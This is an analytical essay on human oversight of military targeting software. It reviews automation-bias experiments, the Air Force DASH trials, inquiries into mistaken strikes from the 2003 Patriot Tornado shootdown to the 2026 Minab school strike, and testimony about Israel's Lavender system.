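In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The trials concern battle management, which includes deciding which forces to send where, by what route and with how much fuel. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first trial, a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025 where military personnel and software developers built prototype tools.

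The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System team led the second trial that summer, with the laboratory's human performance wing and a combat training squadron. Henley (2025) reported the initial results on behalf of one of the Air Force's own units in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. The software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people working alone. A short Royal Australian Air Force notice with the same title adds that the recommendations were comparably accurate and that the software did not replace the operators' judgement. The squadron's commander told the U.S. Department of War that his unit tests new tools under conditions resembling real battle management.

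The third trial took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took about 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's options met that standard. The Air Force described these results as initial.

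The Air Force both ran the trials and reported the results, and it compared the best software with typical human performance. Even so, the difference is large. If people's own plans fail about half the time, giving them more of the work does not automatically make an attack safer. But a tactically valid plan can still send aircraft against the wrong building, and the published figures do not include such errors.

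These figures also measure how options are generated, not how an officer chooses between them. Suppose software offers an officer 30 plans in one minute. Reading each for 20 seconds would take ten minutes, over half of the 18 minutes saved, while an officer who accepts the first plan on the list could finish in seconds. Both would count as human decisions, and the reported speeds and success rates would be the same.

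### What a simulator leaves out

Participants in simulator experiments know that nobody will die. The MIT researchers paid people 10 dollars an hour, offered a 50-dollar prize for the best performer, and deducted 45 points for a wrongful attack. In a real operation, an operator who expects people to die might look longer before approving an attack, while one who is afraid for troops under fire might approve it sooner. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

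The experiments also leave out pressure from superiors. In the MIT simulation, commanders sent questions about the situation, but the instructions ranked answering them last of six tasks. No commander demanded to know why a target had not been destroyed, and no participant had to justify a refusal to a superior who controlled their promotion. Real operators may therefore find it harder to use a veto than these participants did.

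The experiments also didn't test how operators perform after long periods on the job. Hancock notes that real targets appear far less often than his did, which makes finding them a test of sustained attention, and that longer trials might have revealed lapses that his short ones did not. The Air Force laboratory saw complacency within a single experiment, and months of mostly correct recommendations would give it much longer to develop. But the MIT participants had at most a few hours of practice, and Mitchell and colleagues warned that substantial further training could change their results significantly. Experienced operators may know better than these volunteers where a system tends to fail, or they may have stopped checking for its errors.

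## Experiments on accepting or rejecting a machine's target advice

The simulator experiments did not show whether operators would catch a wrong identification. Other researchers have asked people to identify a target, then shown them a machine's answer and recorded whether they changed their own. The results seem to conflict. In one pair of experiments, people changed correct answers to match a robot's random ones. Military cadets in another experiment rarely did so, and Israeli military personnel in a third study seemed to trust software too little.

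### A robot that gave random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 undergraduates to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, the students saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The students answered from memory which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A humanoid robot then gave its opinion, and the students answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

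The robot disagreed with the students in half of the trials, whatever the right answer was. It had introduced itself as fallible and told them that the decisions were theirs. They did not know that its advice was random, and nobody told them whether their answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so the students could not avoid harm by refusing to fire.

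When the robot disagreed, the students reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications. In 61.9 per cent of these cases, their decision on whether to fire went against their first identification. When the robot agreed, they kept their identification 98.8 per cent of the time. Their first identifications were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but after the robot disagreed, only 53.8 per cent of their final identifications were right, little better than chance.

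Random advice did this much damage because there were only two possible answers, so the robot was right to disagree only when the student was wrong. The students were right 72 per cent of the time, so about 72 per cent of the robot's disagreements were mistaken. The published averages imply that in every 100 disagreements, the students changed about 38 right answers to wrong ones and 20 wrong answers to right ones. They therefore gave up roughly half of the correct answers that the robot disagreed with. They showed some judgement, since they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire.

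The second experiment involved 423 American adults online and three on-screen robots: the humanoid, a box-like machine that talked in the same way, and the same machine giving its opinions as text. People reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications when a robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9 per cent with the humanoid and 65.1 per cent with the text version, which is the closest of the three to real targeting software. In a press release, *Study* (2024), UC Merced reported that about two-thirds of people had let a robot change their minds. The figure is a share of decisions, however, and the same person could reverse one and keep the next.

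Participants could look at the unmarked photograph for as long as they wanted, so a lack of time to deliberate cannot explain their deference. But more time was of little use, because the symbol had disappeared and the photograph could not show what it had been. An officer who sees only a location and a score would likewise gain little from more time.

How unreasonable these people were is debatable. In the first experiment, students who reversed an answer had rated their confidence in it at about 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. In the second, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Anyone who believes an adviser is better at a hard task has good reason to follow its advice. These people still showed automation bias, but they had no way of finding out how accurate the advice was. An armed force can test its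 software and tell operators the result, just as *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) truthfully told participants that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time.

The robot also affected people who kept their answers. Their confidence rose by about 16 points when it agreed with them, even though its responses were random. An officer who has already judged a truck to be a launcher could likewise become more certain because software no better than chance happens to agree.

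Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Their participants had committed to an answer before the robot gave its advice, so answering first is evidently not enough protection on its own.

### Identifying aircraft with a guide

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by comparing features such as its wing and tail shape with a guide. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft and some features were partly or wholly hidden. In most of these ten rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst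 and could change their answer. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure is not directly comparable with the 58 and 67 per cent in the drone experiments, which cover only trials in which the robot disagreed. The advice was right half of the time, so it would have disagreed with people in about half of the rounds, however good they were at the task. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, people changed their answer in up to 46 per cent of disagreements.

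The main finding is that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers most often, in about 25 per cent of rounds with AI advice. Those with the least switched in about 20 per cent, and those with the most in about 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias, because they know enough to be confident in it but not enough to see its limits. However, these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure willingness to follow AI, which is only part of automation bias.

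The experimenters also told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still being tested. Participants followed the adviser more often when it was described as well tested, although it was no more accurate. This was sensible given what they had been told, but it means that a reassuring description can increase deference even when the software is no better.

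### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where Samotin works. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared accuracy only in the easier rounds, because in the harder ones a hidden feature could make it impossible to check the answer against the guide.

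In easy rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9.0 per cent. Both figures understate the problem, because the AI was right in about half of those rounds and could not mislead anyone in them. In a separate analysis of rounds with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI predicted rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

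Even those rates include people whose first answer was wrong and who therefore already agreed with the mistaken AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) is stricter and counts overtrust only in cases where the person's first choice was right and the AI was wrong. One can estimate the same figure for the aircraft experiment by assuming that people were as accurate in the easy rounds as during practice, when cadets scored 77 per cent and the public 52 per cent.

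| How often people followed wrong AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of easy rounds in which the AI was wrong (predicted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Share of those rounds in which the person had been right (estimated) | about 10% | about 35% |

The cadets did better on every measure, but the size of the problem depends heavily on the denominator. The last row is the most comparable to the drone experiments, in which people gave up half or more of their correct answers. In that row, the young members of the public gave up about a third of theirs and the cadets a tenth.

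### Whether people rejected good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, which they call "algorithm aversion". They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that the cadets' training had not reduced this tendency. Algorithm aversion can be as deadly as automation bias, and they cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct computer identification.

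The figure of about 45 per cent is probably far too high. The paper describes its analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the reported number of rounds is too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, there should be about 519 easy rounds with AI advice of any kind. The paper reports 516, about twice the number expected if it had counted only contradictions. The public's total of 1,592 also matches all easy rounds with AI advice.

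If so, the AI gave correct advice in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. At the cadets' practice accuracy, about 199 of their first answers in these rounds would already have been right, leaving about 59 to correct. The cadets corrected 29 of these and left about 30 wrong, so they rejected about half of the corrections they needed. Those 30 rounds are about 6 per cent of all 516, not much more than the share in which they followed bad advice. The cadets kept their first answer in 229 of the 258 rounds, or nearly nine in ten, but counting all of these as aversion would include the 199 or so in which they had no reason to switch.

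The same calculation suggests that the public rejected about 80 per cent of the corrections they needed, so the cadets may have had a real advantage that the nearly equal percentages in the paper don't show. These estimates are rough, and the gap would shrink if the public did better in the easy rounds than in practice. But the published figures are not good evidence that the two groups were equally averse to AI, or that aversion is the bigger problem. Kahn and colleagues caution that someone who keeps an answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the software.

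Calling these refusals a bias is also questionable, because the AI was right half of the time, while the cadets were right about three-quarters of the time in practice. A cadet who always ignored the AI would have done better than one who always followed it, though the cadets could not know that. They switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of well-judged trust. In the experiment, however, the description had no connection with accuracy.

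### Why people deferred more in the drone experiments

The clearest difference is that the aircraft participants could check the machine's answer. In the easy rounds, they had a guide and could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. The drone participants had only their memory of a briefly shown symbol. They deferred to the machine more, even though they had unlimited time to deliberate and the aircraft participants had only seconds.

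*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, points the same way. In 2024, participants viewed simulated battlefield scenes and said whether they would shoot. Some had software that detected, tracked and labelled objects, and others did not. In straightforward scenes, where people were confident in what they saw, the software did not significantly affect their choices. This is mildly reassuring about automatic tracking that leaves a clear picture on the screen, but the labels also did not help people decide better.

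Comparing separate experiments cannot prove that being able to check was the cause, because they differed in many other ways. The robot, for instance, argued its case twice, once before the second answer and again before the decision to fire. The nine-country survey allows a cleaner comparison because the same people did easy and hard rounds. They switched only about three percentage points more often in the hard rounds, when they had less time and less to see. But many were close to guessing throughout, and the average score in the practice rounds was 2.65 out of 5, so the easy rounds may not have been very easy for them.

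Training could explain why cadets deferred less than the public, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decision-making. But the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, and lived in nine countries. The cadets took part three years later at a single American academy, and only 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey. They may have been more motivated than people answering an online survey, and they received a small amount of course credit. Neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores significantly predicted who followed wrong advice after controlling for being at West Point. The experiment cannot show what protected the cadets, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved it was training.

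The advice was right only about half of the time in all of the experiments. This high error rate probably matters too, though it doesn't explain the difference between the experiments. Armed forces would be unlikely to keep using software that bad, and a user who learned of its errors would probably soon stop trusting it. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* cites earlier research, including 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people may overreact to a single poor recommendation from an algorithm. The people in the drone experiments never learned that the robot had been wrong, so they had no chance to react this way. In war, too, operators may not learn for weeks, if ever, that a strike killed the wrong person.

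### Military personnel and targeting staff

The largest experiments on military personnel suggest that they trust targeting software too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a detailed replica of a real decision-support system for targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the software's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. These findings come from the paper's abstract, which the security specialist Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*.

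The two experiments are important evidence against the view that soldiers inevitably approve whatever software recommends. According to a reader's comment below Schneier's post, both compared recommendations from AI with those from human analysts, and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that description is right, aversion here means being less willing to approve a strike because software recommended it. Whether this reluctance is a mistake depends on whether the software is at least as reliable as the analyst. When many civilians are at risk, a commander may be right to want the extra hesitation.

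Explanations can also increase trust in wrong advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants with AI experience who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer in 51.1 per cent of cases where they had been wrong and the AI right, but also in 36.9 per cent of cases where they had been right and the AI wrong. If a targeting system's explanations had a similar effect, officers would correct some of their own mistakes but also accept some of the software's.

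These results don't establish how experienced targeting staff behave. The drone experiments used students and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. The cadets had military training but were about 22 years old on average and still at the academy. Experience could make staff better at spotting bad advice, or more complacent about it.

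Targeting staff also often see the software's answer before forming their own. In the drone and aircraft experiments, people had to make their own identification first, which gave them a judgment to defend. An officer who opens a file already labelled "launcher" has made no such judgment and may find it harder to notice an error. The officer's superiors can also decide how much scrutiny the label gets. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could call for more trust in software than it deserves, and they attribute the results of the Israeli system Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. An officer who follows such a procedure may approve the wrong target even without automation bias.

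Even so, the experiments indicate how much the number of mistaken targets approved could depend on whether staff are careful or deferential. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are mistakes that staff could recognise. If staff followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did, an estimated 10 per cent of the time, they would approve about 5 of the 50. If they followed it as often as the students in the first drone experiment, they would approve about 27. Software this accurate might also make staff less careful, as a review cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests.

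## Investigations of mistaken attacks

When an attack kills the wrong people, investigators sometimes reconstruct what the operators saw, what they could have checked and how long they had. In the four cases below, operators had between about a minute and several years, and all had full authority to hold fire.

### A Patriot battery and a British Tornado

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose software tracks and classifies the objects its radar detects.

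The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen wrongly identified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic friend-or-foe query, got no answer, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The UK Ministry of Defence published the conclusions of its board of inquiry in 2004. The board found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much too broad, because they covered types used worldwide instead of the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that with this picture the crew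 would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

Some later accounts blame the shootdown mainly on speed. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds and describes the operator as effectively a witness. But the board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Ten seconds also seems too short for the radar to detect the aircraft, the software to classify it, the crew to query it and the interceptor to reach it. Perhaps the figure originally referred to a single part of the engagement.

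The crew had only a minute, and more time might well have saved the Tornado. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified it if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. They had only a symbol and an unanswered query to go on, and they would not have learned much from looking at these for longer unless the symbol changed. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation propose for lethal decisions would have made no difference, because the crew already had sixty seconds.

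In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's wartime record. It said that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software, and it recommended giving crews more involvement and control. The crew that fired on the Tornado was formally in the loop because it made the decision to fire, but nearly everything it knew about the target came from the software.

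### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles to them. The US Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from its data tapes that it had measured the airliner correctly. The aircraft was climbing steadily along a commercial route, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But crew members reported a military code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Shortly before he fired, one of them reported it at 7,800 feet and descending,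 when it was at about 12,000 feet and climbing.

The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment querying that spot after the airliner flew on. Fogarty's team attributed the wrong altitude reports to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious effort to make the evidence fit the attack the crew expected.

The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing the fight against the gunboats. In that time, the ship sent repeated radio warnings, and he let the aircraft come closer than the range at which he had first meant to fire. An officer also told him that it might be a commercial flight. But the warnings went unanswered, which seemed to confirm the threat, and the reports reaching him became more alarming even though the data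 on the screens did not.

Aegis gave the crew of the *Vincennes* correct measurements and left them to identify the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as a crew rejecting a correct computer identification, but the crew seem to have misread the data rather than distrusted the machine. This makes the case weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it first appears. It is stronger evidence that adding people to a decision can make it worse, because crew members gave the captain a false altitude when the correct one was available from Aegis.

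The displays made that mistake easier. They showed altitude as a number on a small screen, without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next, which people do badly under fire. The Navy correctly concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but that conclusion gave too little weight to the flaws in the design.

The captain of a nearby US frigate, the *Sides*, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. But the aircraft was not flying towards his ship, so he had less to fear from being wrong.

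### Operators of air defence systems

Bode and Watts, two international relations scholars, discuss both shootdowns in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined four that were involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that as machines took over more of the work, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator may have almost nothing to do for hours, then have seconds or minutes to decide whether a fast and complicated system is wrong.

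Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack. Operators must understand how the system reaches its decisions, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the system's output instead of over-trusting it. They should also be able to abort the attack.

The first condition adds to the measures of time, information and power to stop. The Patriot crew might have had reason to doubt the symbol if they had known how loosely the software defined an anti-radiation missile. They could have learned this in training months earlier, without needing extra time that night. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary but warn that it is not a cure-all, because some limits on control come from the complexity of the systems.

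The Tornado case fits Bode and Watts's argument well. The *Vincennes* case fits it less well, at least on the Navy's account, because much of the trouble came from people actively handling and passing on data. A crew that had relied more passively on Aegis's altitude readings would have known that the aircraft was climbing. Bode and Watts also argue that control depends more on how people and machines interact when the weapon is used than on earlier decisions, such as those made during development. That is plausible for air defence, where the target appears minutes before the decision, but in deliberate targeting an error can enter the target's file years before anyone launches a weapon.

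### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021 US forces were evacuating people from Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and commanders expected another attack. Intelligence reports pointed to a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. Drone crews followed one for about eight hours as its driver made several stops, including one near a building they linked to Islamic State. They saw men load what they took for explosives. When the car pulled into a courtyard, they destroyed it with a missile.

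The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US-based aid organisation, and the courtyard was part of his family's home. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, but admitted less than three weeks later that it was a mistake.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of law and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The team already suspected the car, so errands that would otherwise have looked ordinary looked like preparations for an attack. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, when the team still had time to stop. Said considered the child easy to miss for anyone not looking for one.

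This case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that operators keep control as long as they can watch the target. The crews had live video, an unbroken track and far more time than any air defence operator. They saw who got into the car, where it stopped and what people put in it, which is the information tracking is supposed to provide. However, they had no way to find out that their first assumption was wrong, because the video could not show who employed Ahmadi or what was inside the containers.

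Eight hours was also a short time to watch a suspect. Staff who plan a strike on a suspected militant may study his routine for days so that they can tell an unusual journey from a normal one. In Kabul, the fear of another bombing ruled that out, so the crews could not compare Ahmadi's movements that day with his normal routine.

People watched the car in Kabul, and nothing public suggests that targeting software picked it. Supporters of automation could argue that if software had followed the car, some of the team might have spent the day investigating its owner instead. That could have helped, but only if somebody had doubted the identification enough to check it. To counter confirmation bias, Said recommended procedures that would give somebody the job of challenging the team's interpretation. A force could introduce that role with or without automatic tracking, but tracking software could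 free up hours for the person doing it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab while children were in class. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two US Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other counts put the death toll above 170.

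No final official findings on the school strike are public. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, the US headquarters responsible for the Middle East, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). NPR confirmed that preliminary work pointed to the United States, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the head of Central Command acknowledged in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. As of September, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

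Accounts of the investigation's progress differ. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had not started the final phase, according to *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites the same CNN report but describes a delayed intelligence review. Officials told Bloomberg, however, that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. These reports may refer to different pieces of work. In October, senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), from the Russian regional news site 72news.ru and based on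 reporting in *The Atlantic*, still described the causes as undisclosed.

In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). If so, the missiles hit what their operators aimed at, and the mistake was in selecting the target. The mission found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes and had reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the mission's view that US forces acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The mission relied on 73 interviews, satellite images, video and other material, but Washington did not answer its requests for information, so the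 mission was better placed to judge what the building was than to establish what US staff knew.

Outdated data are the best-supported explanation so far. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. The Los Angeles Times reports that an analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. For almost seven years, therefore, US intelligence held information that could have saved the school, but in a system where the people approving targets would not see it.

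It is less clear why the site became a target on the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, whose navy was a high priority. According to Ynet, the UN mission found that US forces had intelligence that a senior commander was there and did not verify it sufficiently. Both accounts may be true, but an outdated database entry and a false report about a person require different checks.

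Evidence about the role of AI is thinner and partly contradictory. Klare (2026) calls that role unclear in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He cites a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also officials who told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The officials in the later account describe a smaller role for AI than choosing the school: staff entered the site, with its wrong classification, into Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and command software, along with other possible targets, and it came out of that process as a recommended target for the first day.

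According to the same officials, some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, it reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. If these accounts are right, staff relied on a check that the software was not making. This resembles automation bias, except that they trusted the absence of a warning instead of a recommendation. But the accounts come from anonymous officials describing an unpublished investigation, and they do not establish that the strike would have been avoided without AI.

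Time pressure also contributed. The officials said that an order for an overwhelming opening attack had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. None of the time saved seems to have been spent rechecking this site. The Pentagon had also cut most of its specialists in preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the school, though the officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error. But the school was a fixed site whose new use had been visible for years, so checking it against a recent satellite image would not have required hours of surveillance.

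### How the cases compare

| | Time available | What operators could check | Power to stop | Causes that investigators identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | A symbol and an unanswered query | The crew could hold fire | Broad software criteria, poor communications, rules and training |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Correct data on altitude and transponder code | The captain could hold fire | Crew errors under stress |
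| Kabul, 2021 | About 8 hours | Live video, but little about the driver | The team could stop until launch | Confirmation bias and poor communication |
| Minab, 2026 | Minutes for some planning steps, years to correct the file | An outdated record, with newer evidence held elsewhere | Staff could remove the target before launch | No published findings; officials cite old data, haste and reliance on Maven |

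The people who could have stopped these attacks did not, because they thought they were hitting the right target. A veto protects only against errors that somebody has noticed. Better communications might have given the Patriot crew a reason to hold fire, and a correct altitude report might have given one to the captain of the *Vincennes*. An easier way to cancel the attack would not have helped either of them.

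Extra time would have had very different effects in these cases. It would probably have saved the Tornado, whose symbol was likely to change, and perhaps the airliner, which would have kept climbing. In Kabul, if the team had followed the car for another hour, it could easily have misinterpreted another innocent errand. In Minab, extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a newer image or search the other intelligence system. The critics are right that haste is dangerous, but a rule guaranteeing more time would have addressed only part of the problem.

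The cases differ most in the information operators had and how they used it. The Patriot crew lacked the information they needed, and the *Vincennes* crew had it but misread it. The Kabul team had plenty of video but could not answer the decisive question from it. In Minab, the evidence existed but apparently did not reach the people approving the strike. A useful test is whether operators had access to something that could have proved the identification wrong, and a reason to look at it. Counting the feeds on the screen is less useful because it would rank the Kabul team near the top.

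### Attacks that never lead to an inquiry

Investigations of mistaken attacks can show how operator control fails, but not how often, because they examine only attacks that went wrong. When an operator notices a child and holds fire, there is usually no public report. Bode and Watts's study has the same limitation, because they chose their four systems on the basis that each had been involved in a failure.

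In the earlier example of 50 mistaken targets, careful staff approved 5 and deferential staff approved 27. An inquiry into any of those strikes would find that a person had approved it. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that human approval had failed every time in both headquarters, although the careful staff had stopped 45 of the 50.

The Defense Science Board task force noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, with some 60 Patriot units deployed. It estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between a Patriot unit and a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could kill friendly crews. Patriot's record that spring was bad enough to need fixing, but the Tornado shootdown alone cannot establish whether operators with more control would have made fewer mistakes overall, and they might also have let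 real missiles through.

Hindsight and the choice of investigator also affect what inquiries find. A child in the video is easier to see for someone who already knows one is there. The British board, investigating the loss of a British aircraft, found many faults in an American system, while the US Navy found that its own system had worked and that its crew had erred. Both may have been right, but who investigates can influence which contributing causes are emphasised, even when all the facts are correct.

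Armed forces could fill part of the gap by recording which attacks operators called off and why, much as civil aviation collects reports of near misses.

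## Testimony about Israeli target selection in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war have described their routine to journalists, including how long one of them spent on each name on a list of suspected militants. The officers are anonymous and the Israeli military disputes their accounts, but these are probably the closest public evidence to a measurement of how long each decision takes in a real war. Inquiries into mistaken attacks rarely describe operators' routine work.

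The war began after fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240 on 7 October 2023.

### The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes sites to attack, including tunnels and rocket launchers. *'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation published in November 2023 by +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call, reports that the system also proposes private homes where suspected militants live. According to The Jerusalem Post, an analyst vets the proposals, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank".

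+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), also produced with Local Call, reports that the Lavender software learns the characteristics of known militants and scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants. Anyone who scores above a threshold becomes a potential target. A book that the magazine attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include changing phones every few months and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

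The Where's Daddy software tracks people who are already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have reached home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. The software does not choose the people it tracks and cannot check whether they were listed correctly, so it would follow a wrongly listed man home as efficiently as it would a militant.

The tracking software gives an officer much less information than continuous video would. The officers described receiving alerts, and the mistakes they recalled suggest that the software largely followed phones. An officer who received an alert would not have seen who was carrying the phone or who else had gone into the building.

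### Twenty seconds per name

The April 2024 investigation relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They said that in earlier wars the military attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Staff had to cross-check the evidence against each commander, find his address and find out when he was home. They could do this by hand for a few dozen people.

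The officers said that after 7 October the military made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target of this kind, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members before the war and did not know who many of them were. Lavender supplied the names, as many as 37,000 at one point.

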